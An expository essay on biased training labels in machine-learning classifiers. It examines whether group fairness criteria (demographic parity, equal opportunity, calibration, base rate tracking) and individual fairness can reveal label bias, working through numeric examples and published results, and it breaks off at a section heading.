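# What group fairness and individual fairness can and cannot reveal about biased labels

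## Biased labels and the two kinds of fairness definition

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use classifiers, computer programs that sort people into categories such as "likely to repay" and "likely to default". Most classifiers learn from records of past cases. Each record contains a description of a person and a label, the category to which that person supposedly belongs. A learning algorithm fits a rule that reproduces the labels from the descriptions. If errors in the labels harm some people more than others, the rule will tend to be wrong in the same way.

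Researchers use two families of definitions to judge whether a decision rule is fair. Group fairness compares statistics between groups, such as men and women, while individual fairness compares people who are alike. Researchers designed both mostly to assess a classifier's predictions. Whether either can also expose a fault in the labels is a harder question, because people usually check predictions against the labels.

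### True labels, recorded labels and predictions

The true label is the fact or judgement that a label should capture, such as whether an applicant is qualified. The recorded label is the one in the data, and the prediction is the classifier's output for that person. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, write these as Y*, Y and Ŷ. A developer can measure how often Ŷ differs from Y by testing the classifier on held-out records. This test can't measure how often Y differs from Y*, because Y* is usually missing from the data.

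In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) assume that there is a true labelling function, which nobody observes, and a biased one, which generates the data. The biased function represents someone who tries to label accurately but has prejudices. They note that the true function is difficult to learn without some assumption about how the two are related. They assume that the biased function is as close to the true one as a given amount of unfairness allows.

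A surprising label can be correct. In the model in *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019), even the best possible classifier errs on some people because it cannot predict every label correctly from the available information. For example, an applicant with a thin CV who turns out to be excellent has a positive true label. In a second step, the model flips some positive labels in the disadvantaged group to negative, and only those people are mislabelled. So when a label disagrees with a good predictor, either the person is unusual or the label is wrong, and the disagreement alone is not enough to tell which.

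Label bias also differs from random error. Purely random error gives every label the same chance of flipping, whoever the person is. If 500 people in a group of 1,000 are qualified, flipping a random fifth of all the labels marks about 100 qualified people as "unqualified" and about 100 unqualified people as "qualified", so the base rate (the share of the group with a positive label) stays at about 50%. Flipping only a fifth of the qualified people's labels lowers the recorded base rate to 40%. With a true base rate p, random error at rate e gives a recorded rate of p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, while one-sided error at rate v gives p(1 − v). If p is not one half, random error also moves the recorded rate, always towards one half. Collecting more records from the same source averages out random error but does not reduce systematic error.

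Labels can also be wrong in the other direction, with true negatives labeled as positives. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) gives an example in which one group's labels are all correct, while in the other group every true positive is labeled correctly but each true negative has a 70% chance of being labeled positive. This is the error to worry about when the positive label means "offender".

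Biased labels do more harm in some data sets than in others. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) took seven well-known data sets and flipped a chosen share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data, leaving the test data unchanged. They then compared true positive rates, the share of people with a positive label whom the classifier accepts. On Adult, a data set about income, the gap between men and women was 0.08 with no flips, 0.21 when a fifth of women's positive labels were flipped, and 0.52 when four fifths were. When four fifths of the women were instead deleted from the training data, the gap was 0.09. On Folktables, a data set about employment, the gap between ethnic groups rose only from 0.05 to 0.09 even when every positive label in the disadvantaged group was flipped. They found that flipping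 labels widens the gap more when a person's other features reveal their group, which they do very well in Adult and poorly in Folktables. All these figures rely on the original test labels, which may themselves be biased.

### Where label bias comes from

The most familiar source of label bias is the annotator, the person who assigns the label. Blum and Stangl give the example of a résumé-scoring system whose training labels are the past scores of a prejudiced hiring manager. Uneven carelessness can also bias labels, even without prejudice. An annotator who makes mistakes at the same rate on every file produces random error, but one who reads familiar-looking CVs closely and skims the others produces label bias.

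Annotators also increasingly check labels that a machine has proposed instead of writing their own, according to *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 annotation papers from 2020 to 2025. Annotators who check labels this way are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the extra work of disagreeing with it, so a systematic error in the machine's suggestions can survive human review.

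A second source is the proxy label, a measurable stand-in for something that is hard to observe. In examples from Guerdan and colleagues, cost of care stands in for medical need, re-arrest for reoffending, and a supervisor's review for job performance. Arrests depend on policing as well as on offending. Chouldechova and Roth (2018) observe in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* that arrest data, especially for drug crimes, probably over-represent minority populations that the police watch more heavily. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) recount the health-care case in *Fairness On The Ground*. African-American patients tended to incur lower costs than white patients with the same level of need, so an algorithm that predicted cost understated how ill the African-American patients were.

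Nobody need have made a mistake in such a record. The cost figure may be right to the dollar, and the error enters only when someone reads it as a measure of illness. Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment for catching this, the Oracle Test: imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly, and ask what would still worry you. Whatever remains is likely to concern the label rather than the prediction. (Some writers, Ceccon and colleagues among them, use "proxy" for something else, a feature such as a first name that gives away a person's group.)

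The third source is majority voting. For tasks that call for judgement, such as deciding whether a comment is hateful, developers often ask several annotators and keep only the majority's answer. Suppose that one annotator in ten belongs to the group a comment insults, and that five annotators, drawn at random, judge each comment. Members of that group will then form the majority on fewer than one comment in a hundred. If they recognise an insult that others miss, the majority's answer will nearly always miss it too. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports that majority voting often obscures the opinion of the people a statement targets.

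Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured individual annotators' agreement with the majority label using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the emotion "disgust", 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3. On a sentiment task, White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37. That difference is statistically significant but small compared with the spread within each group, and the same data showed no significant difference by gender or political affiliation. Low agreement may also mean that an annotator was inattentive, and people dispute whether tasks like these have a single true label.

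### Definitions that compare groups

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) illustrates the two kinds of definition with a hiring example. An employer uses a model to choose whom to interview, finds that it favours men, and adjusts it. A man who then gets no interview complains that women with very similar qualifications did. He is comparing individuals, whereas the employer was comparing groups. According to Chouldechova and Roth, group definitions give a guarantee about the average member of each group, while individual definitions set constraints that apply to specific pairs of people.

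Four definitions of group fairness matter most here. In the formulas below, G is a person's group, either A or B, and P(… | …) is the share of people with the second property who also have the first. A value of 1 means "positive" or "accept", and 0 means "negative" or "reject".

Demographic parity requires the classifier to accept the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

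Under demographic parity, if 40% of group A's applicants get a loan, 40% of group B's must too. The formula doesn't use labels, so anyone who knows the decisions and the applicants' groups can check it. Ceccon and colleagues consider it especially relevant where reliable labels are hard to get and people want the positive decision, as in employment and credit.

Equal opportunity looks only at people with a positive label, and requires the same true positive rate in each group:

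P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equalised odds keeps that requirement and adds a second one for people with a negative label, whom the classifier must wrongly accept at the same rate in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced both definitions. A classifier that reproduces every label exactly always satisfies them. Hardt and colleagues count this as an advantage over demographic parity, which would rule out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups' base rates differ.

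Calibration applies to classifiers that give each person a score S, such as an estimated probability of repaying. Among people with the same score, the same share must turn out positive in each group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

The version of calibration in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) also requires the score to match the actual rate of positives, so that among people who score 0.7, 70% are positive in group A and 70% in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a calibrated score can have the same average for positives in both groups, and the same average for negatives in both groups, only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

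Equal opportunity, equalised odds and calibration all need Y, and theoretical work tends to assume that Y is correct. Hardt and colleagues call it the true outcome, and Kleinberg and colleagues define positives as people who "truly possess" the property. Someone auditing a real system has only the recorded label to use instead. Bakalar and colleagues, who worked on fairness at Facebook, observe that researchers writing about these measures often acknowledge that labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias.

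### Definitions that compare individuals

The standard definition of individual fairness comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. For every pair of people x and y (here two persons, not a person and a label), a classifier h must satisfy

D(h(x), h(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

The right-hand side is the similarity metric, which measures how far apart two people are for the task at hand, from 0 for people who are alike in every relevant respect up to 1. The term h(x) on the left is the set of probabilities with which the classifier gives x each possible outcome, and D is the distance between two such sets. For a yes-or-no decision with the simplest choice of D, this is the difference between the two people's chances of acceptance. If x and y are 0.1 apart and x has a 70% chance of getting a loan, y's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

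Individual fairness depends heavily on the distance metric d. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey, gives a hiring example where the distance between two candidates uses their difference in job experience, divided by the largest such difference in the data. If the largest difference is 20 years, two candidates two years apart differ by 0.1 on this measure. Dwork and colleagues say that the metric should ideally express the truth about who is similar, but that in practice it will be society's best approximation. The individual fairness condition doesn't itself use labels, though the choice of metric may bring them back in.

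The condition limits how differently a classifier may treat similar people but allows it to treat different people alike, so a lottery that gives everyone the same chance always passes. The condition is very strict on classifiers that never randomise. Their acceptance probabilities are all 0 or 1, so D is always 0 or 1, and any two people less than 1 apart must get the same decision. A cutoff that separates two such people violates the condition. Dwork and colleagues therefore work with randomised decisions. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) gives a looser version, which requires only that people within some small distance of each other receive predictions within another small distance.

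Since agreed metrics are scarce, auditors often use cheaper checks. One is the consistency score of Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*. For each of N people, an auditor finds the k people whose recorded features are closest, and compares the person's outcome with the average outcome of those neighbours:

consistency = 1 − (1/N) × the sum, over all N people, of | own outcome − mean outcome of the k neighbours |

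With k = 5, a rejected applicant whose five nearest neighbours were all accepted adds 1 to the sum. An accepted applicant with four accepted neighbours adds 0.2. A score near 1 means that similar people mostly get similar outcomes. The score averages over everyone, so a few glaring cases barely change it. If ten of 2,000 applicants each add 1 to the sum, together they lower the score by only 0.005. Zemel and colleagues apply the formula to predictions, but an auditor can test recorded labels directly by using them as the outcomes. The features used to find the nearest neighbours then serve as the similarity metric.

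The other check is the attribute-flip test. An auditor changes only the protected attribute in a person's record, for instance from female to male, and runs the classifier again. In the notation of the Dwork condition, the auditor checks whether h(x, s) = h(x, s′), where s is the recorded attribute, s′ is the changed one and x is everything else. Benítez-Peña and colleagues treat this as a special case of individual fairness that compares a real applicant with a hypothetical one who differs only in the protected attribute.

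The twin is crude because everything else in the record stays the same. Counterfactual fairness, a stricter idea, uses a causal model to work out what the rest of the record would have looked like had the attribute been different. *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (2021), a survey, discusses it alongside the Dwork condition. If the test only flips the attribute, a classifier that never receives the attribute passes automatically, even if it can infer it from other features. In tests by Ceccon and colleagues, a simple model that guessed gender from the other features in the Adult dataset ranked a random man and a random woman in the right order about 93% of the time.

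### A worked example

We can compare these definitions using an invented example. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, 500 of whom are truly qualified. Group A's labels are all correct, but in group B, 200 of the qualified applicants are labeled "unqualified". All 200 come from one district, and the data include each applicant's district. Model 1's decisions match the recorded labels, and model 2's match the applicants' true qualifications.

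| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly qualified | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified, but labelled unqualified | 0 | 200 |
| Recorded as qualified | 500 | 300 |
| Recorded base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Accepted by model 1 | 500 | 300 |
| Accepted by model 2 | 500 | 500 |

This case is close to the labelling model of Blum and Stangl, who also assume that the groups have equal true base rates and that the only errors are positives labelled as negatives in one group. They concede that equal base rates may not be realistic everywhere. The main difference is that their errors are scattered at random among the group's positives, whereas here they all fall in one place. In the terms of Ceccon and colleagues, the share of flipped positives here is 200 out of 500, or 0.4.

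A model can copy a pattern of errors only if something in the data identifies the people affected. For model 1, the recorded district does this. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), a study of programs that trace outlines in images, found that when the data encoded group membership, biased labels worsened results for the affected group and left the other largely unharmed. Earlier work cited in the study suggests that the errors may spread to both groups when the groups are hard to tell apart.

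Both models are simpler than anything a developer would build. Neither makes learning errors, so any difference between them comes from the labels. Model 1's predictions match every recorded label, and model 2's differ from 200 of them.

Suppose an auditor receives the applicants' records, the recorded labels and both sets of decisions, but not the table's row for the truly qualified. Which comparison would show her a problem, and would it lead her to group B as a whole, to the district, or to the 200 people themselves?

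## The case for comparing groups

The auditor can start by counting, using only the files she has. Half of group A's recorded labels are positive, compared with 30% of group B's. Model 1 accepts people at those same two rates, while model 2 accepts half of each group. These counts already give her reason to look harder at group B's labels and at model 1.

### Small wrongs add up

Suppose that two groups each have 1,000 people, and a hiring manager marks down one in ten of group B's qualified applicants. Group B's recorded base rate drops from 50% to 45%, and 50 of its 550 negative labels are wrong. An investigator who checks one of those 550 labels has a one in eleven chance of finding a mistake, and will struggle to prove it, because some promising applicants really are unqualified. Comparing the groups' totals is more informative, because chance alone would produce a gap of five points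 or more only about one time in forty. With 10,000 people in each group, it would almost never do so, but with 100 in each, a five-point gap would be unremarkable.

Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, argue that group fairness is much more practical than individual fairness because it has more statistical power, meaning a better chance of detecting a real effect. They say the two share a principle, but group fairness measures the total discrimination against a group rather than each person's share of it. They add that individual fairness requires an unbiased test of whether two people are alike, and that anyone with such a test could use it directly to build an unbiased classifier.

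Averages also lose information. Buyl and De Bie cite Berkeley's admissions figures for autumn 1973, when the university accepted 44% of men and 35% of women. Women had the higher acceptance rate in all but two of the departments they show, but women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. So a gap can be real but arise somewhere other than where an auditor first looks.

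Good treatment of some members of a group can also offset bad treatment of others in the group's average. An auditor can split the groups more finely, and splitting group B by district would reveal the problem in the worked example, but she has to know which split to try. Each extra yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of subgroups, so ten of them would divide the 2,000 applicants into 1,024 subgroups of about two people each. Subgroups that small lack the statistical power that made group comparisons attractive.

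### A comparison that needs no labels

Because demographic parity doesn't use labels, biased labels can't distort the measurement. Model 1's acceptance rates differ by 20 points, and correcting every label wouldn't change that gap. Equal opportunity does use labels, so biased ones can hide a problem. Measured on the recorded labels, both models accept every "qualified" applicant in both groups, and the auditor sees nothing wrong with either model.

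She can apply the same count to the recorded labels and estimate how many are wrong. Suppose she assumes that the groups have equal true base rates, and that the only errors are qualified people in group B labelled as unqualified. Then the share of group B's qualified applicants who were mislabelled is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4, or 200 people, which is exactly right. Blum and Stangl infer the error rate in this way too. But the answer depends on the first assumption. If only 30% of group B were truly qualified, the same calculation would still give 200, even though nobody had been mislabelled.

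Matching base rates don't prove that the labels are sound, either. Blum and Stangl give an example, applied here to a group of 400 people, of whom 100 are qualified. Half of the qualified people receive a negative label, and two thirds of the unqualified people never enter the data. That leaves 200 records, 50 of them positive. The recorded base rate is therefore 25%, the same as the true one, so comparing base rates doesn't reveal the mislabelling.

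### Base rate tracking

Demographic parity counts any gap in decisions as a violation, even where the groups really do differ. Base rate tracking, a criterion that the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed in 2022, permits a gap of a particular size. It applies to scores, and requires that

mean score of A − mean score of B = base rate of A − base rate of B

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, presents base rate tracking as a group version of the Dwork condition and divides it into two requirements. The gap in scores between groups must be no larger than the gap in their base rates. It must also be no smaller, so that the classifier doesn't treat different groups as if they were the same.

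For Eva, the advantage over the individual version is that group similarity has a definite measure. Suppose that a program predicts who will like the next James Bond film. It is hard to say what makes two people similar for this purpose, and equally accurate models may give different answers. For two groups, he argues, the relevant similarity is simply how close they are in the share of members who like the film. (Swapping a strong and a weak applicant's scores within one group leaves its mean unchanged, a case for which he turns to other group criteria.)

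Base rate tracking is weaker than calibration. Stewart, Eva and colleagues prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (2024) that a calibrated score always satisfies it, if calibration requires scores to match actual rates. Each group's mean score then equals its base rate. In one of their examples, two groups have base rates of 2/3 and 1/3, and everyone in the first scores 5/6 while everyone in the second scores 1/2. The scores are too high by 1/6 in both groups, so they aren't calibrated, but they still track base rates because the difference between the groups' scores equals the difference between their base rates.

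Even this weaker criterion conflicts with equalised odds. For a group with base rate μ, let f₀ be the mean score of its negatives, and f₁ the average amount by which its positives fall short of a score of 1. A little algebra gives

mean score − μ = f₀ − μ(f₀ + f₁)

Base rate tracking requires the left-hand side to be the same for both groups. Equalised odds for scores requires f₀ and f₁ to be the same for both. Both criteria can hold only if the groups have the same μ, or if f₀ and f₁ are both zero, which means perfect prediction. In the worked example, the recorded base rates are 50% and 30%, so any score that sometimes disagrees with the recorded labels must fail at least one of the criteria. This is true whether or not the labels are biased, so the auditor can't take such a failure as a sign of label bias.

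A more basic difficulty is that she needs a source for the base rates. Suppose she takes them from the recorded labels and treats each model's decisions as scores of 0 and 1. Model 1's average scores differ by 0.2 between the groups, which equals the recorded gap, so it satisfies base rate tracking. Model 2's average scores don't differ, so it fails. With the true base rates, she would have reached the opposite verdict on both models. If she applied only the first half of the criterion to the recorded labels, both would pass.

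Eva writes that statistical criteria such as base rate tracking concern the fairness of predictions, not the fairness of the process that generated the data, and he does not offer base rate tracking as a test of labels. This limit is reasonable, but an auditor who has only the recorded base rates will favour the model that copies the errors in the labels.

The same difficulty arises with real data. In *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Crespo, Rando and colleagues applied base rate tracking to COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. They used four measures of how far average risk scores departed from each ethnic group's recidivism rate, and found significant deviations on all four. But recidivism rates come from records, and if uneven policing has exaggerated the recorded difference between the groups, base rate tracking permits a larger gap in scores than it should. Buyl and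 De Bie argue that nobody can measure fairness in this setting without the true outcomes.

### Group fairness as a repair

Group fairness definitions can also constrain training. Blum and Stangl prove that an algorithm trained only on biased labels, but required to satisfy equal opportunity on them, will sometimes find the classifier that is best on the true labels.

Their model starts from that best classifier, h*, which accepts the same share p of each group. Each person's true label differs from h*'s prediction with probability η, independently of everything else. Each positive label in group B then turns negative with probability ν.

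If each group has 1,000 people, with p = 0.5, η = 0.1 and ν = 0.5, then h* accepts 500 people in group B, of whom 450 are truly positive. Half of those 450 are recorded as negative, so the 500 people have 225 positive labels and 275 negative ones. Plain training picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest recorded labels. Accepting these 500 people disagrees with 275 labels and rejecting them disagrees with 225, so the learner rejects them. It also rejects the other 500, few of whom are positive, and so accepts nobody in group B.

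Of the people in group B whom h* accepts, a fraction (1 − η)(1 − ν) are recorded as positive. Once this fraction falls below one half, plain training rejects the whole group. This happens when ν exceeds about 0.44 for η = 0.1, but only about 0.29 for η = 0.3, so less label bias is enough to shut a group out when outcomes are harder to predict.

Equal opportunity can prevent this because h* still satisfies it on the biased labels. In the example, h* has the following record when someone scores it against them:

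| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People accepted | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Recorded positives accepted | 450 of 500 (90%) | 225 of 250 (90%) |
| Recorded negatives accepted | 50 of 500 (10%) | 275 of 750 (37%) |

The flips remove the same fraction of positives from the people h* accepts and from the people it rejects, so h*'s true positive rate in group B stays at 90%. The rule that plain training selects uses h* for group A and rejects everyone in group B. Its true positive rates are 90% and 0%, which violates equal opportunity. Under that constraint, a rule that rejects everyone in group B must also reject everyone in group A, which raises total disagreements from 350 to 750. Using h* for both groups produces only 400.

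To show that no other rule does better, Blum and Stangl start from an arbitrary rule that satisfies equal opportunity. They change it step by step, never increasing its disagreements with the biased labels, until it is a blend of h* with either "reject everyone" or "accept everyone". The number of disagreements changes in a straight line along such a blend, so the lowest point must be at one of the ends. That leaves three candidates, and two inequalities decide between them. Let r be group B's share of the population, and let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of group B's positives and negatives who make it into the data at all:

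(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

If the first holds, h* beats rejecting everyone, and if the second holds, it beats accepting everyone. When no records are missing, β₊ and β₋ are both 1. The second inequality is then always true, and the first simplifies to

1 − 2η > 2rν(1 − η)

For η = 0.1 and groups of equal size, equal opportunity recovers h* for any ν up to about 0.89, twice the limit for plain training. If group B makes up less than about 44% of the population, it recovers h* for every ν below 1, because group A's accurate labels then carry more weight. The theorem assumes unlimited data.

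Equalised odds can't recover h* here because it requires equal false positive rates in both groups. The people whose labels flipped now count as negatives, and h* accepts most of them, so its false positive rate is 10% in group A and 37% in group B, as the table's last row shows. If no label is wrong and the only fault is that some of group B's positives are missing from the data, equalised odds recovers h* under the same condition as equal opportunity.

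Blum and Stangl also call demographic parity inadequate for both flipped labels and missing records, but their counterexample involves missing records. In it, half of each group is positive and h* classifies everyone correctly, but half of group B's positives are missing from the data. As a result, h* accepts half of group A but only a third of the people left in group B. When labels are flipped and no records are missing, h* accepts equal shares of the two groups, as in the table's first row.

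Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, work out exact conditions for demographic parity. When no records are missing, these reduce to the conditions for equal opportunity, so the two constraints work equally well against flipped labels alone. The conditions for demographic parity also hold in Blum and Stangl's counterexample. That can be correct only if the learner checks parity against the full population rather than the surviving records. Equal opportunity does not require knowing who is missing, so it applies more widely.

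### From the model to real scores

Sharma and Deshpande extend the theorem to cases where the rate η varies from person to person, as long as it stays below some ceiling and the groups' true base rates remain equal. The same two inequalities, with the ceiling in place of η, then guarantee recovery. They also prove that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient when η is constant.

They also consider labels that pass through several rounds of bias, and show that the rounds have the same effect as a single round of stronger bias. If each round flips a fifth of group B's remaining positives to negatives, then with η = 0.1 plain training rejects the whole group after three rounds. With groups of equal size, equal opportunity does not fail until the tenth round.

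Another extension drops the assumptions about how the true labels arise, but lets the classifier decline to decide uncertain cases. Equal opportunity then recovers the best such classifier's decisions on everyone it decides, provided that those decisions satisfy equal opportunity. Some such option is needed because the dropped assumptions had ruled out borderline cases. In Blum and Stangl's model, everyone's chance of being positive is either η or 1 − η, so biased labels can shift the cutoff a long way between those two values without changing any decision.

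Real applicants include borderline cases. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, study a lender who sets a cutoff on a continuous score. The lender's records understate group B's chance of being qualified by the same factor at every score. A rule trained to satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity on these records also satisfies that criterion on the true labels. But the biased records raise the cutoffs for both groups, so the lender turns away qualified people in each. A rule trained to equalise false positive rates on these records doesn't equalise them on the true labels.

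The best constraint also depends on the direction of the error. If the records instead show unqualified members of the advantaged group as qualified, demographic parity and equal false positive rates still work, but equal opportunity in general does not.

Liao and Naghizadeh tested this on FICO credit scores, treating the published repayment rates as true and lowering them for Black borrowers in the training data. Without a constraint, the most profitable rule excluded all Black borrowers even at fairly low levels of bias. Each fairness constraint prevented that. On the Adult data and a German credit data set, classifiers trained on biased labels were sometimes more accurate with a fairness constraint. So a group constraint can undo part of the damage from biased labels on realistic data, though it doesn't recover the best rule exactly.

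### When the assumptions fail

All these results depend on assumptions about the groups and the errors. Blum and Stangl's result requires equal true base rates, an assumption they defend for cases such as certain crimes, where arrest rates differ widely between groups that offend at similar rates. Where base rates differ, the equal opportunity constraint does harm. Suppose that h* rightly accepts 50% of group A and 30% of group B, with η = 0.1. Even with unbiased labels, its true positive rates are then 90% and 79%, so equal opportunity would rule it out although it is the best classifier.

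The other assumption is that flips fall evenly on group B's positives. The worked example violates it because all 200 errors are in one district, where every qualified applicant has a negative label. The inequality still holds. Model 2 is the best classifier there and makes no mistakes, so η = 0, and with ν = 0.4 and r = 0.5 the inequality becomes 1 > 0.4. If the errors had been scattered at random, training without any constraint would have worked, since about 60% of group B's qualified applicants in each district would still have had a positive label.

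Equal opportunity doesn't help the learner here, because both models satisfy it on the recorded labels. Training then selects model 1, which matches all of those labels. Blum and Stangl's second repair gives group B's recorded positives extra weight until the group's base rate matches group A's. In this case, each would count 2.33 times. This repair also fails, because the district has no recorded positives to weight.

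Demographic parity excludes model 1, but it doesn't lead the learner to model 2. Accepting the 300 recorded positives in group B and only 300 people from group A produces 200 disagreements with the recorded labels. So does accepting 500 from each group, or any equal number in between. If the learner accepts 500 people from group B, the additional 200 could be anyone with a negative label, qualified or not, since each adds one disagreement. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, make the same point about the health-care algorithm that used cost as a proxy for illness. Rebalancing the rates is not enough, because changing the wrong patients' labels can take the data further from the truth.

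Favier and colleagues also show how to test the two assumptions together. Suppose a group's positives keep their labels at some fixed rate and its negatives never flip. Then no type of applicant can have a higher share of recorded positives than that rate. The group's true base rate is therefore at most its recorded base rate divided by the highest share of recorded positives in any type. Similar reasoning about the negatives gives a lower limit. Both limits still hold when labels flip in both directions, provided that true positives remain more likely than true negatives to have a positive label. If the ranges for two groups don't overlap, equal base rates and evenly spread flips can't both be true.

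In one of their invented data sets, 50 of 90 men and 40 of 90 women have positive labels, and the share with positive labels is between 1/3 and 2/3 for each sex at every level of education. The true base rate could be anywhere from 1/3 to 5/6 for men and from 1/6 to 2/3 for women. These ranges overlap, so the assumptions may hold, but the records alone can't narrow the shared base rate any further than 1/3 to 2/3.

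The worked example fails the test. In both groups, some types of applicant have only positive labels and others have only negative ones, so the true base rate must be exactly 50% for group A and 30% for group B. With real data, the auditor would have to estimate these shares from limited samples, so the result would be less clear. Here she can conclude that either the groups truly differ or the errors are concentrated on particular kinds of people, but she can't tell which from the test.

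## The case for comparing individuals

In the worked example, every error in group B's labels lowered the group's recorded base rate, so the auditor could find a gap by counting. Errors in both directions may cancel out and leave no gap, so a group's average can look right even when many of its members have wrong labels. This is the main reason for comparing individuals. Benítez-Peña and colleagues likewise conclude that meeting group criteria does not by itself guarantee fair treatment for individuals.

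### Equal rates, wrong people

When Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, they described several ways to mistreat people without breaking demographic parity. In the "self-fulfilling prophecy", a firm deliberately accepts unqualified members of a group so that it can later cite their poor record to justify rejecting the group. A firm can also produce such a record by accident if it picks members of the group at random. Dwork and colleagues mention firms that interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to invite the strongest ones.

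Suppose that groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, half of them qualified. A firm hires the 500 qualified people from group A and picks 500 people from group B at random. The acceptance rates are equal, but about 250 qualified members of group B lose their places to unqualified ones. A year later, all the hires from group A have done well, but only about half of those from group B have. These performance records are correct, but a classifier trained on them would learn that people from group B are half as likely to succeed. A selection that passes a parity check can therefore bias the next classifier even if every label is correct.

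In "reverse tokenism", a bank rejects an outstanding applicant from the advantaged group. It can then point to that rejection when a less qualified applicant from the other group complains of discrimination. If the bank's decisions later serve as labels, the rejected applicant's label is wrong. One rejection among 1,000 applicants changes the group's acceptance rate by only 0.1 percentage points, too little for an auditor to notice. The Dwork condition rules out such a rejection if the bank gives very similar applicants a good chance of a loan.

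Dwork and colleagues give two more examples in which parity holds. In the first, the most talented students tend to study engineering in one group and finance in the other. An employer who ignores group membership, and so looks for finance graduates in both groups, gets the strongest candidates from one and weaker candidates from the other. In the second, an advertiser shows an advert to equal shares of two groups, but chooses people who are likely to want the product in one group and people who almost certainly won't in the other.

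### Errors that cancel out

Many labels are past decisions, so the same patterns can end up in training data. In a modified version of the worked example, each group has 200 graduates of North College and 200 of South College, half of them qualified. Group A's labels are all correct. In group B, a hiring manager labels every North graduate "unqualified" and every South graduate "qualified", and labels everyone else correctly. Model 3 copies the recorded labels.

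| Group B | Applicants | Truly qualified | Recorded as qualified, and accepted by model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North College | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| South College | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Other colleges | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

The manager has marked down 100 qualified people and marked up 100 unqualified ones, so the recorded base rate is still 50%. Model 3 accepts half of each group and matches every recorded label, so it misjudges those 200 people. It still satisfies equal opportunity, equalised odds, calibration and base rate tracking, because all four are measured on the recorded labels. The test that Favier and colleagues devised for equal base rates and evenly spread flips does not detect the bias either, because its estimate of the true base rate is exactly 50% for both groups.

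The Dwork condition exposes the problem if the similarity metric puts equally qualified people at distance 0 and everyone else at distance 1. Model 3 rejects 100 qualified people and accepts the other 900, which makes 90,000 pairs of equally qualified people with different decisions. There are another 90,000 such pairs among the unqualified. (Finding a metric this good is a serious difficulty, since it would have to reflect people's true qualifications.)

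With the same metric, the condition also detects the one-sided errors from the original example. Dwork and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the gap in acceptance rates between two groups can't exceed the "earthmover distance" between them, which is the average distance between partners when members of the two groups are paired as closely as possible. Groups A and B are both half qualified, so everyone can have a partner at distance 0. A classifier that satisfies the condition must therefore accept equal shares of the two groups, and model 1 violates it because it has a 20-point gap. With a sound metric, the condition would detect both kinds of error, whereas demographic parity detects only the one-sided kind.

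### Would error rates expose the swap?

Eva accepts that base rate tracking misses swaps of this kind, but he gives three replies. He argues that the Dwork condition's success means little until someone finds a principled way to choose the metric. He also doubts that a swap within group B is unfair to group B, since some members gain while others lose. Finally, he notes that base rate tracking can be used alongside other measures, and that error rates and calibration within the group will reveal when a program swaps the scores of many qualified and unqualified people.

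The point about error rates is right if the auditor knows the true labels. The table gives group B's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) for model 3 and for a model that classifies everyone correctly. In group A, both models have a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0% on either set of labels.

| Group B | Scored against true labels | Scored against recorded labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model 3 | TPR 80%, FPR 20% | TPR 100%, FPR 0% |
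| Accurate model | TPR 100%, FPR 0% | TPR 80%, FPR 20% |

An auditor with the true labels sees that model 3 has a problem in group B, but with the recorded labels, model 3 looks perfect and the accurate model appears to treat group B badly. Eva's reply is about a program that swaps scores while the outcomes stay correct, and it doesn't apply to swapped labels.

He gives the same replies to reverse tokenism. Even with true labels, though, rejecting one qualified person out of 500 lowers group A's true positive rate only from 100% to 99.8%. Error rates would expose a bank that rejected dozens of token applicants, but the bank needs to reject only one. Eva may be right about whether a swap is unfair to the group, but an auditor looking for wrong labels has 200 to find either way.

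### Finer groups

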